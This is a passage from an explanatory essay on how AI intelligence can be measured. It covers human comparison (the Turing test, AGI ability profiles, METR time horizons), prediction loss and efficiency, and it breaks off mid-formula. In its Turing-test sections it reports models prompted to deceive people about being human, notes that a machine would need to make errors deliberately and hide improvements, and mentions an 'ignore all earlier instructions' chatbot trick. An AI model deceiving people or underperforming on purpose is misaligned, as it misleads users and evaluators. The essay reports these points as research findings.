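# What It Means for an AI System to Become More Intelligent: Comparison with People, Efficiency and Prediction

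## What must be settled before an AI system can be called smarter

A measure of machine intelligence is a rule for deciding which of two AI systems is more intelligent and, on some measures, by how much. Researchers rely on such a rule whenever they say that a new model improves on an old one, and most heavily when they make claims about recursive self-improvement. In one definition of that term, among several rivals, a system produces a better successor, which in turn produces a better one. Researchers have not agreed on a rule. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and found no standard one, although they thought many were equivalent despite their different wording.

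### Good's argument and the ordering it needs

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), is the classic account of machine self-improvement. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and declined to guess what principles they would devise.

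The definition compares machines with people, so if two machines both outdo every person at everything, both are ultraintelligent and the definition gives no way to rank one above the other. The argument depends on that ranking, since its next step is that one such machine builds a better one. The premise about design already requires a ranking too. A machine surpasses every engineer at designing machines only if its designs rank above theirs, so the ordering of machines must continue past the best that people could build.

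An obvious repair is to compare the machines activity by activity and count machine B as better than machine A if B does at least as well at every activity and strictly better at one or more. This gives a partial order, which leaves many pairs unranked. For example, a successor that proves more theorems than its predecessor but drafts worse contracts is neither better nor worse. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes the same problem in software. If a program has one job, its programmers can count its errors or time its runs. With general-purpose software, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, so it is hard to claim that the new version is an improvement at all. Ranking such pairs requires a set of weights on the activities, which Good's argument doesn't provide.

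In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates the argument for an intelligence explosion and makes its assumptions explicit. He writes AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Let δ be the margin by which the first AI+ exceeds its creator. If every system in the line can create another that exceeds it by at least δ, enough steps lead to AI++. Chalmers says this assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. The argument also requires more than an ordering of systems, because δ and the gap between human and mouse are distances. Chalmers grants that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps its logarithm, on which it fails. He therefore admits only measures that agree well enough with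 intuition. This restriction is reasonable near the human level, where people have intuitions to consult, but much weaker far above it.

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that drops the word "intelligence". It requires a capacity G such that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with G, and a second capacity H that people care about and that rises along with G. This version doesn't require one overall ranking of minds. Programming ability might serve as G, but the argument would then still require a way to rank programmers who are all better than any human programmer.

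Sceptics of an intelligence explosion tend to make the same assumption as believers. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, doubts that an explosion is coming but "will simply suppose" that intelligence exists and can be measured and compared. Hutter (2012) is an exception. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, he thinks Chalmers cleverly avoided the question of what intelligence is, and asks what an explosion could mean to outside observers if a society of very advanced machines looked like random noise to them.

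### Mahoney's request for a working model

On 15 June 2008 Matt Mahoney, a programmer who works on data compression, posted *Is there a model for RSI?* to SL4, a mailing list about the singularity. Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement, meaning a simulated environment in which agents raise their own intelligence "or some appropriate measure". He ruled out genetic algorithms, in which programs change at random and a test chosen by someone else determines which survive, and simulations that feed the agents outside information on how to improve. In a follow-up on 20 June, he specified that the parent must have sole authority to judge the fitness of its children. Without an outside test, the agent itself has to contain a measure of intelligence.

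Mahoney gave some reasons for optimism, including that people improve themselves through schooling and that computers keep getting faster, but he also raised four objections.

- A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity.
- An agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.
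- Nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200.
- As far as Mahoney knew, there was no non-evolutionary example of the process in humans, animals, machines or software.

Peter de Blanc called the claim about complexity incorrect within days (quoted in a reply on the list by McCabe, 2008), but the claim about testing has persisted. Mahoney concluded that if self-improvement is possible, simple agents in a simple world should be able to show it, and that without such a model there is little reason to think humans are on the threshold of it. This does not follow if the ability appears only near the human level, because toy models will then fail for a reason that does not apply to larger systems. Chalmers allows that a system well below human level might be able to start the process, but does not find it obvious that any such system exists. In September 2008 Mahoney answered his own request with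 *A model of RSI*, a message announcing a draft paper with a definition and a self-improving program that he called "rather trivial".

### Three kinds of measure

Human-comparison measures score a machine by how closely it resembles people or by how it compares with what people can do. Examples include Good's definition, any examination written for people, and any test in which a human judge picks the better answer. These measures require no theory of intelligence, and they cover the abilities that people care about. They are harder to use at the top of the scale, as Mahoney's remark about IQ suggests. An IQ score places a person within a population. On the usual scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 76 billion would score 200, so there is nobody to calibrate the test on at that level.

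Efficiency measures score a system by how little computing, data or time it needs to reach a given result. Legg and Hutter's collection includes some definitions of this kind. Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as making optimal use of limited resources, including time, and Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum define it as rapidly finding an adequate solution in an immense space of possibilities. Speed can be measured as well above human level as below it, but it may not be a measure of intelligence. Chalmers stipulates that a system which merely runs faster, with no other relevant change, has not become more intelligent. Anyone who adopts an efficiency measure has to reject that stipulation or explain which gains in efficiency count as gains in intelligence.

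Prediction measures score a system by how well it predicts sequences, or by the difficulty of the sequences it can predict. The sequence supplies the right answer, so no human judge is needed. These measures have a long theoretical history and became a policy matter in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed them as a shared standard for AI developers. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, "or, equivalently, predictor", on a very large body of data. Explaining why compressors and predictors are equivalent takes some mathematics.

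### Programs and shortest descriptions

A program is a finite string of bits that tells a computer what to do. A universal computer is one that can imitate any other computer, given a suitable program. Ordinary laptops are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory, and so are the common programming languages. To measure the length of programs one first picks a universal computer, or language, as the reference machine. Call it *U*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is then the length in bits of the shortest program that makes *U* print *x* and stop:

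$$K_U(x)=\min\{\,|p| : U(p)=x\,\}$$

A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. The first million binary digits of π look random, but they also have low complexity, because a short program prints them too. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself can print it.

The length of the shortest program that prints a string depends on the reference machine, but only up to a constant. If the shortest program for *x* in the language *V* is 5,000 bits long, the machine *U* can print *x* by running that program through an interpreter for *V*. The total is 5,000 bits plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every *x*. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but for short ones it can be larger than the rest of the total, so which of two short strings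 is simpler depends on the machine.

No program can compute *K* for every string. If one could, a few added lines would make it go through all strings in order of length and print the first whose complexity exceeds *n* bits. The length of the combined program would be a constant plus the roughly log₂ *n* bits needed to write down *n*. For a large enough *n*, the program would be shorter than *n* bits and yet print a string that no program of *n* bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. Upper bounds are still easy to get, because the length of any program that prints *x* is one.

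### Prediction, loss and compression

Predicting a sequence here means assigning a probability to every symbol that could come next, before seeing which one does. If the prediction gave probability *p* to the symbol that appears, the penalty is −log₂ *p* bits. This is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for 1/2, and 2 bits for 1/4. The loss is the average penalty per symbol, and perplexity is 2 raised to the loss when the loss is measured in bits.

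Two predictors read the string ABAB, written in an alphabet of four letters, A to D. The flat predictor always gives each letter a probability of 1/4. The pattern predictor starts the same way, but after seeing AB it gives a probability of 1/2 to the letter that would continue the alternation.

| Next symbol | Flat: probability | Flat: bits | Pattern: probability | Pattern: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
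| A | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| A | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Whole string | 1/256 | 8 | 1/64 | 6 |

The flat predictor has a loss of 8/4 = 2 bits per symbol and a perplexity of 2² = 4, so it does as well as someone guessing among four equally likely letters. The pattern predictor has a loss of 6/4 = 1.5 bits per symbol and a perplexity of 2^1.5, or about 2.83. But when it puts half of the probability on one letter, the other three get only 1/6 each if they share the rest equally. If the third letter had been C, the pattern predictor's penalty for that letter would have been about 2.6 bits, compared with 2 for the flat predictor. Probabilities must sum to one, so no predictor can do well on every string.

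The totals of 8 and 6 bits are also close to the sizes of the files in which the two predictors could store the string using arithmetic coding. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the four letters in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the part belonging to the letter that came, and divides that part by the next set of probabilities, repeating this until the string ends. After ABAB, the flat predictor leaves an interval 1/256 wide and the pattern predictor leaves one 1/64 wide. The sender then transmits a binary fraction inside the interval. The fraction needs about −log₂ of the interval's width in binary digits, plus a bit or two of overhead, so a wider interval takes fewer digits. A receiver with the same predictor can repeat the divisions and read off the letters. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, notes that on long sequences the overhead stays within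 a couple of bits in total, so practically every bit saved in prediction is also saved in storage.

A compressor can also be treated as a predictor. If it stores a string in *L* bits, it has in effect given that string a probability of 2 to the power −*L*, so a shorter file means a higher probability. A predictor, a decoder and the coded data together make up a program that prints the original string, so their combined length is an upper bound on the string's Kolmogorov complexity. That total includes the length of the predictor, which the loss leaves out.

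Loss and perplexity always rank predictors in the same order, but they differ on the size of the gaps between them. From the flat predictor to the pattern predictor, loss falls by 25 per cent and perplexity by about 29 per cent. Writers in this debate use the two measures interchangeably. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, plots "log-perplexity", which is another name for loss.

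### The two stages of training

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, learn in two stages. In pretraining, the model starts with random internal settings, called weights, and processes a huge body of text. At each point it assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. Greene points out that this procedure reduces the loss, the average penalty defined above, so pretraining is literally training in compression. A model can also lower its loss by memorising its training text, so testers measure loss on held-out data, which is text kept out of training. The OpenAI figures that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyse come from a fixed held-out set drawn from the company's own code.

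Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model acts. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is a reply to Pachocki by the chief science officer of Anthropic, a rival developer. Kaplan says that post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. A developer could therefore keep the same pretrained model, improve only its post-training, and produce a system that solves many more problems. That system would be more intelligent than its predecessor on a human-comparison measure, but its pretraining loss would be the same.

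## Measuring machines against people

Researchers compare machines with people in three main ways. The first is to test whether people can tell a machine from a person in conversation. The second is to test whether the machine matches people across a wide range of tasks or mental abilities, which most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) require. The third is to rate the machine by how long the tasks it completes would take a skilled person.

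The case for all of these begins with the fact that people are the only example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) models its definition on human cognition for that reason. If a measure ranked a file compressor above every person, most people would conclude that it measured something other than intelligence. Chalmers relies on the same reference point when he accepts only measures that agree with intuition.

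Most decisions about AI also depend on comparisons with people. Employers and workers want to know whether a system can do a particular job. Safety planners ask whether a model could replace the engineers who build AI systems, or help a novice do what now takes an expert. Nobody can answer these questions from a fall in loss, say from 2 bits to 1.5, without finding out what the better predictor can do.

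### The imitation game

Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each of which tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person. The interrogator may raise any subject, so the machine cannot prepare for a fixed list of questions. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning.

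Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this three-party game with 126 psychology undergraduates, then replicated it with 158 workers from the online platform Prolific. Each participant was randomly assigned to be an interrogator or a witness. Interrogators chatted with both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the human and gave a reason. The AI systems' messages were delayed to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained for analysis.

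GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B each played under two prompts. The minimal prompt gave them the rules, some recent news and the aim of passing as human. The persona prompt also told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and writes very short replies. The older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as baselines. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

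| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators had simply guessed, every machine would have won about half of its games and seemed to pass. ELIZA, the control for this, won far fewer than half of its games in both groups, so the interrogators could tell a weak machine from a person. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won significantly more than half of its games in both groups, so interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the actual human. With the minimal prompt, both language models exceeded Turing's 30 per cent mark when the two groups were pooled,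 but fell just short of it among the undergraduates alone.

It is less clear how well the test measures intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Their verdicts were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried a standard trick for derailing chatbots, such as telling the witness to ignore all earlier instructions. Ignorance was one of the better clues that a witness was human. The persona prompt exploited this by telling the model not to claim wide knowledge, and GPT-4.5 won twice as often with the prompt as without it. Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks cannot be the whole explanation, because in every game the machine has to seem more human than the real person beside it. That is a good argument that the models are skilled at imitation, but Jones and Bergen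 themselves conclude that the game tests humanlikeness directly and intelligence only indirectly.

Turing knew that a machine would have to make mistakes to imitate a person. In his paper's sample conversation, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and then gives 105621, which is 100 too low. He wrote that a machine playing the game should deliberately make arithmetic errors, since accuracy would give it away. He thought it a strong objection that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person, but he set this aside, reasoning that it would not matter if a machine did pass. The objection does matter when the test is used to rank machines, because a successor that makes fewer mistakes than people has to hide the improvement to keep its score. Once interrogators can only guess, the test cannot measure further progress.

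### Matching people's mental abilities

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither named a definition or a test, and adds that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Its comparison table had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game.

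Hendrycks and colleagues had tried to settle the matter a year earlier. They count an AI system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built the theory by giving many people many different mental tests and analysing which scores rise and fall together, since those tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with broad ones such as working memory above narrow ones such as remembering a short list of words. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from it and make each worth ten points, so a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

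| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two models, although developers had released several stronger ones.

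The zeros for memory storage come from tests of whether a system can learn something new and remember it later, such as a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Developers get around this weakness by letting a model reread huge amounts of text each time it works. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and give no credit for them, arguing that they take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. An employer might give them some credit, since a worker with a poor memory and excellent notes can still do many jobs. The disagreement is about whether to score the result or the human ability that normally produces it.

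The definition has advantages over a loose claim about human-level AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definition, rates the psychological approach highly because it draws on a century of test construction and specifies exactly which people it uses as the standard. It also recommends disclosing the choices that the theory leaves open, such as how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight them. These choices can change the result. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, so strength in mathematics makes up for a lack of memory. If they had used a geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the scores), GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both have scored zero and the definition would have shown no progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90 per cent with no memory storage would be functionally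 impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

A deeper problem is that the tests were designed around regularities in human minds. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting this literature. The correlation lets psychologists use a short test to draw conclusions about abilities it did not cover. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues caution in *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests* that it may not hold outside the human population. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a profile that a psychologist would not expect in a healthy adult. Each ability in a machine therefore needs its own test, and a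 high total score supports few conclusions about abilities that were not tested.

### Human working time as a ruler

METR, an evaluation organisation, measures how long a machine's tasks would take people, rather than whether the machine has a human-like set of abilities. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It rates a task's difficulty by the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating.

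METR then fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the value of *t* at which the fraction is 1/2. An agent with a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1 has a predicted success rate of 80 per cent on 2-hour tasks and 20 per cent on 32-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent time horizon is only 2 hours. These hours measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR says that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

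The fitted curve also doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon can track progress over many years because, unlike an exam score, it has no built-in maximum. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

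These numbers apply to the kind of work METR tests, which is mostly software. Its tasks are self-contained, and the people who set the human times start without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. METR therefore warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can do what someone who knows the job does in a day. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

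Evidence from workplaces supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that score highest on its capability index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap must come from the extrapolation, which infers horizons from index scores, and part from the messiness of real work. Naam's ratios do not separate the two. Whatever the share of each, a time horizon is a poor guide to how much of a particular job a model can take over.

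Human time can also be a poor guide to what is hard for a machine. A person might need an hour to multiply two very long numbers by hand, while a pocket computer does it instantly. METR guards against one form of this mismatch by excluding tasks that split easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. Models can also fail on tasks that take people little time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly in single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently on repeated attempts and on close variants of the same question.

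Human completion time is least reliable as a measure for the longest tasks, where it is now most needed. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR more often has to guess the human time for long tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The estimate for the same model also depends on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent.

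METR's tasks include some that everyone who tried has failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for those tasks, for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons changed much more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The evidence that horizons are growing exponentially is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, the doubling time could change too.

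### Imitation without people

Some researchers want to keep Turing's idea but remove the human from it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start by describing the imitation game in general terms, as a population from which to draw a reference subject, a candidate that tries to imitate the subject, a judge, and rules for how they interact. In Turing's version, the population is humanity and the judge is a person, but the same game could use dogs as both subjects and judges.

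In their simplest version, the reference subject is a random computer program *A*, drawn with probability 2 to the power −*K*(*A*), where *K* is a form of the Kolmogorov complexity defined earlier. Short programs are therefore much more likely than long ones. The test sends a random string of bits to *A* and to the candidate, and both reply with a string. The judge only checks whether the replies are the same. The candidate then sees *A*'s reply before the next round begins. If *A* always gives the same answer, a competent candidate will learn this after a few rounds and score perfectly from then on. Most programs are harder to work out. Because the candidate doesn't know which program it faces, it must infer the rule from behavior alone, which makes the imitation game a test of learning and prediction.

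The recursive Turing test builds on this base. Agents that succeed at one level become the subjects or judges at the next, so the standard can rise without reference to people. Getting started is difficult because, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge, a random program is extremely unlikely to show even a little intelligence. They therefore propose to breed the population by testing each generation and keeping the best agents. Nobody knows how many generations it would take to produce an agent interesting to imitate.

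A newer proposal, in Mitropolsky's *What is Intelligence?* (2026), starts from existing AI systems and tests whether one agent can pass as another. Agent *B* talks to a partner that is equally likely to be a second copy of *B* or agent *A* pretending to be *B*, then guesses which it was. Mitropolsky writes *A* ≥ *B* if *B* guesses correctly with a probability of at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. *A* is strictly more intelligent than *B* if *A* ≥ *B* but not *B* ≥ *A*. With ε at 0.05, for instance, *A* ranks above *B* if *B* guesses correctly 52 per cent of the time and *A*, with the roles reversed, guesses correctly 80 per cent of the time. The idea is that *A* can do everything *B* can, as far as *B* can tell, and more.

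This ordering needs to be transitive, meaning that if *A* ranks at least as high as *B*, and *B* at least as high as *C*, then *A* should rank at least as high as *C*. Mitropolsky proves this informally for a modified game in which judges can consult fresh copies of themselves, and for agents that sometimes ask their partner to imitate a third agent and whose own imitations don't depend on what came before. Suppose *A* can pass as *B*, and *B* can pass as *C*. During the first game, *B* may ask its partner to play *C*. If *A*'s version of *C* differed from *B*'s in a way that *C* would notice, *B* could have a copy of itself play *C* and react to the partner's answers, which would expose *A*. But *A* passes as *B*, so *C* cannot notice any such difference. Since *C* cannot tell *B*'s imitation from the real thing, it cannot tell *A*'s from the real thing either.

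The proof ignores the exact size of ε, but it matters over a long line of successors. If *B* detects *A* with an advantage of ε, and *C* detects *B* with an advantage of ε, then *C* may detect *A* with an advantage of 2ε or more. If ε is 0.02, the bound on correct guesses reaches 100 per cent after 25 generations and no longer guarantees anything.

Mitropolsky also says that any two agents are comparable, but the definition does not ensure this. Two systems with different specialities may each fail to pass as the other, which leaves them unranked, as in the activity-by-activity comparison. An agent could also make itself harder to imitate. If every copy of *B* holds a secret cryptographic key, *B* can ask its partner to sign a message with that key, and even a far more intelligent *A* will fail unless it can break the cryptography.

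In the 2025 Turing test, people could not pick out GPT-4.5 when it had a persona prompt, so it ranks at least as high as people on roughly Mitropolsky's definition. To complete the comparison, people would have to try to pass as GPT-4.5, with GPT-4.5 as the judge. If they failed, perhaps because they type slowly or know too little chemistry, the ordering would place GPT-4.5 strictly above people based on five-minute chats. Mitropolsky expects the test to become more demanding as models get better at questioning each other, and was running the first experiments between leading models in March 2026.

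### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

Comparing a machine with people measures its general intelligence only if human intelligence is general. Two prominent researchers disagreed publicly about this in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, said that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is highly specialised. People manage well in the physical world and with one another, but machines easily beat them at chess. In his view, human intelligence seems general to people only because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to solve.

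Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that every finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a brain is roughly a Turing machine, and could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also drew the opposite conclusion from the chess example, because people invented chess, along with science and jet airliners, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

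LeCun accepted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could compute anything, but answered that for most problems such a person would be hopelessly inefficient. He backed this up with a count. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2 to the power 1,000,000 possible input patterns, and a visual task with a yes-or-no answer assigns a yes or a no to every one of them. The number of possible tasks is therefore

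$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

LeCun estimated that about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits would be enough to describe all the connections in a brain. If so, brains can carry out at most 2 to the power 3 × 10¹⁵ different tasks, which is a tiny share of all possible tasks.

LeCun's count is correct, but it applies equally to every possible computer, because each also has a description of limited length. Almost all of the tasks it includes are tables of answers with no pattern, which nobody has reason to solve. The count therefore shows that people lack universal intelligence, which Hassabis had not claimed they have. Chess is better evidence for LeCun, because people care about it and have studied it for centuries, yet they still play far below the level machines have reached.

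LeCun described his disagreement with Hassabis as largely one of vocabulary, and the two agree on most of the facts. They would still interpret a score such as GPT-5's 57 per cent differently. If Hassabis is right, people and machines are systems of the same broad kind, and the missing 43 points are a shortfall in general ability. On LeCun's view, humans are a specialised animal and the score shows how closely a machine resembles them, so a system could become much more capable while its abilities became less like a human's.

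### Where comparison with people runs out

When intelligence is measured against people, a new AI system is more intelligent than its predecessor if people mistake it for a person more often, if it has more of the abilities of an educated adult, or if it can finish tasks that take people longer. A system can improve on one of these measures without improving on the others. For example, a model that can finish longer tasks may be easier to recognise as a machine and score no higher on the abilities of an educated adult.

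Ability tests have a fixed maximum score. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalised Riemann hypothesis. That work is far beyond anything GPT-5 did, but a model capable of it would get the same ten points. Percentile scales go a little further. The "Levels of AGI" framework that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 rises from the median skilled adult to the 99th percentile, and then to a level at which the system outperforms everyone. It does not distinguish between systems that have reached that last level. Language models passed people years ago on some tasks, including predicting the next word of a text.

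The time horizon can rise further before it reaches a limit, but it too depends on people finishing the tasks. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to 2,000 hours, about one working year, in less than two years. METR would then have to pay several people to spend a year on each of its hardest tasks, and by the time they finished, the horizon would have grown about tenfold. Teams could finish sooner on tasks that are easy to split among people, although METR leaves out the tasks that split most easily. Some problems have remained unsolved for more than a century despite people's efforts, so they have no human completion time to record. Human judges could still compare two machines' answers without being able to produce either, but only as long as they can tell which is better.

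## Doing the same work with less computing, data or time

Two AI systems that both get full marks on an exam may differ greatly in how much computing, data or time they needed. Efficiency measures rank systems by these amounts, so they can still distinguish between systems that have reached the top of a scale based on human performance.

### The case for efficiency

With unlimited computing, solving problems takes almost no intelligence. A short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation. Another could prove any provable theorem by generating all possible texts in order of length and checking whether each one is a proof. Neither program needs any knowledge of good moves or promising ideas, but both would run for far longer than the age of the universe. A grandmaster or a mathematician examines only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. On this view, a system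 is more intelligent if it solves the same problems with less work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, turned this idea into a rough measure in essays from 2008. He ranks the outcomes a system could bring about by how much the system prefers them. If only 1 in 1,024 outcomes is at least as good as the one it achieved, the system has exerted log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of optimisation. Someone picking outcomes at random would need about 1,000 attempts to do as well, and each further bit doubles that number. If an engineer gets the same result by testing only four designs and keeping the best, the testing accounts for about 2 of the 10 bits, so the other 8 must come from knowing which designs were worth testing.

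Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation by the resources used, and he required the system to do well in many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but people can learn to build both. However, the ratio can change even when the method stays the same. Random search gains 1 bit of optimisation from 2 attempts and 10 bits from about 1,000, so its bits per attempt fall from 0.5 to 0.01. It makes more sense to compare the resources needed for the same result, or the results achieved with the same resources.

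The argument from blind search also has a gap, because it assumes that a solution is easy to recognise. No amount of computing will show which of two untested drugs works better if the relevant facts are not in the computer, so the scarce resource for problems like this is data.

### Chollet's definition

The best-known definition based on data comes from François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC tests. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks they weren't told about in advance, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent. Skill alone doesn't count as intelligence, because a developer can produce any amount of it with built-in knowledge or extra practice.

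In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

$$I=\underset{T}{\text{average}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

- *T* is a task within the chosen scope, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value that the person doing the measuring places on solving it.
- *C* is a course of training that brings the system up to that level, and *p* is its probability. Courses that fail add nothing, so an unreliable learner scores lower.
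- *G* is the generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the solution goes beyond what worked in training.
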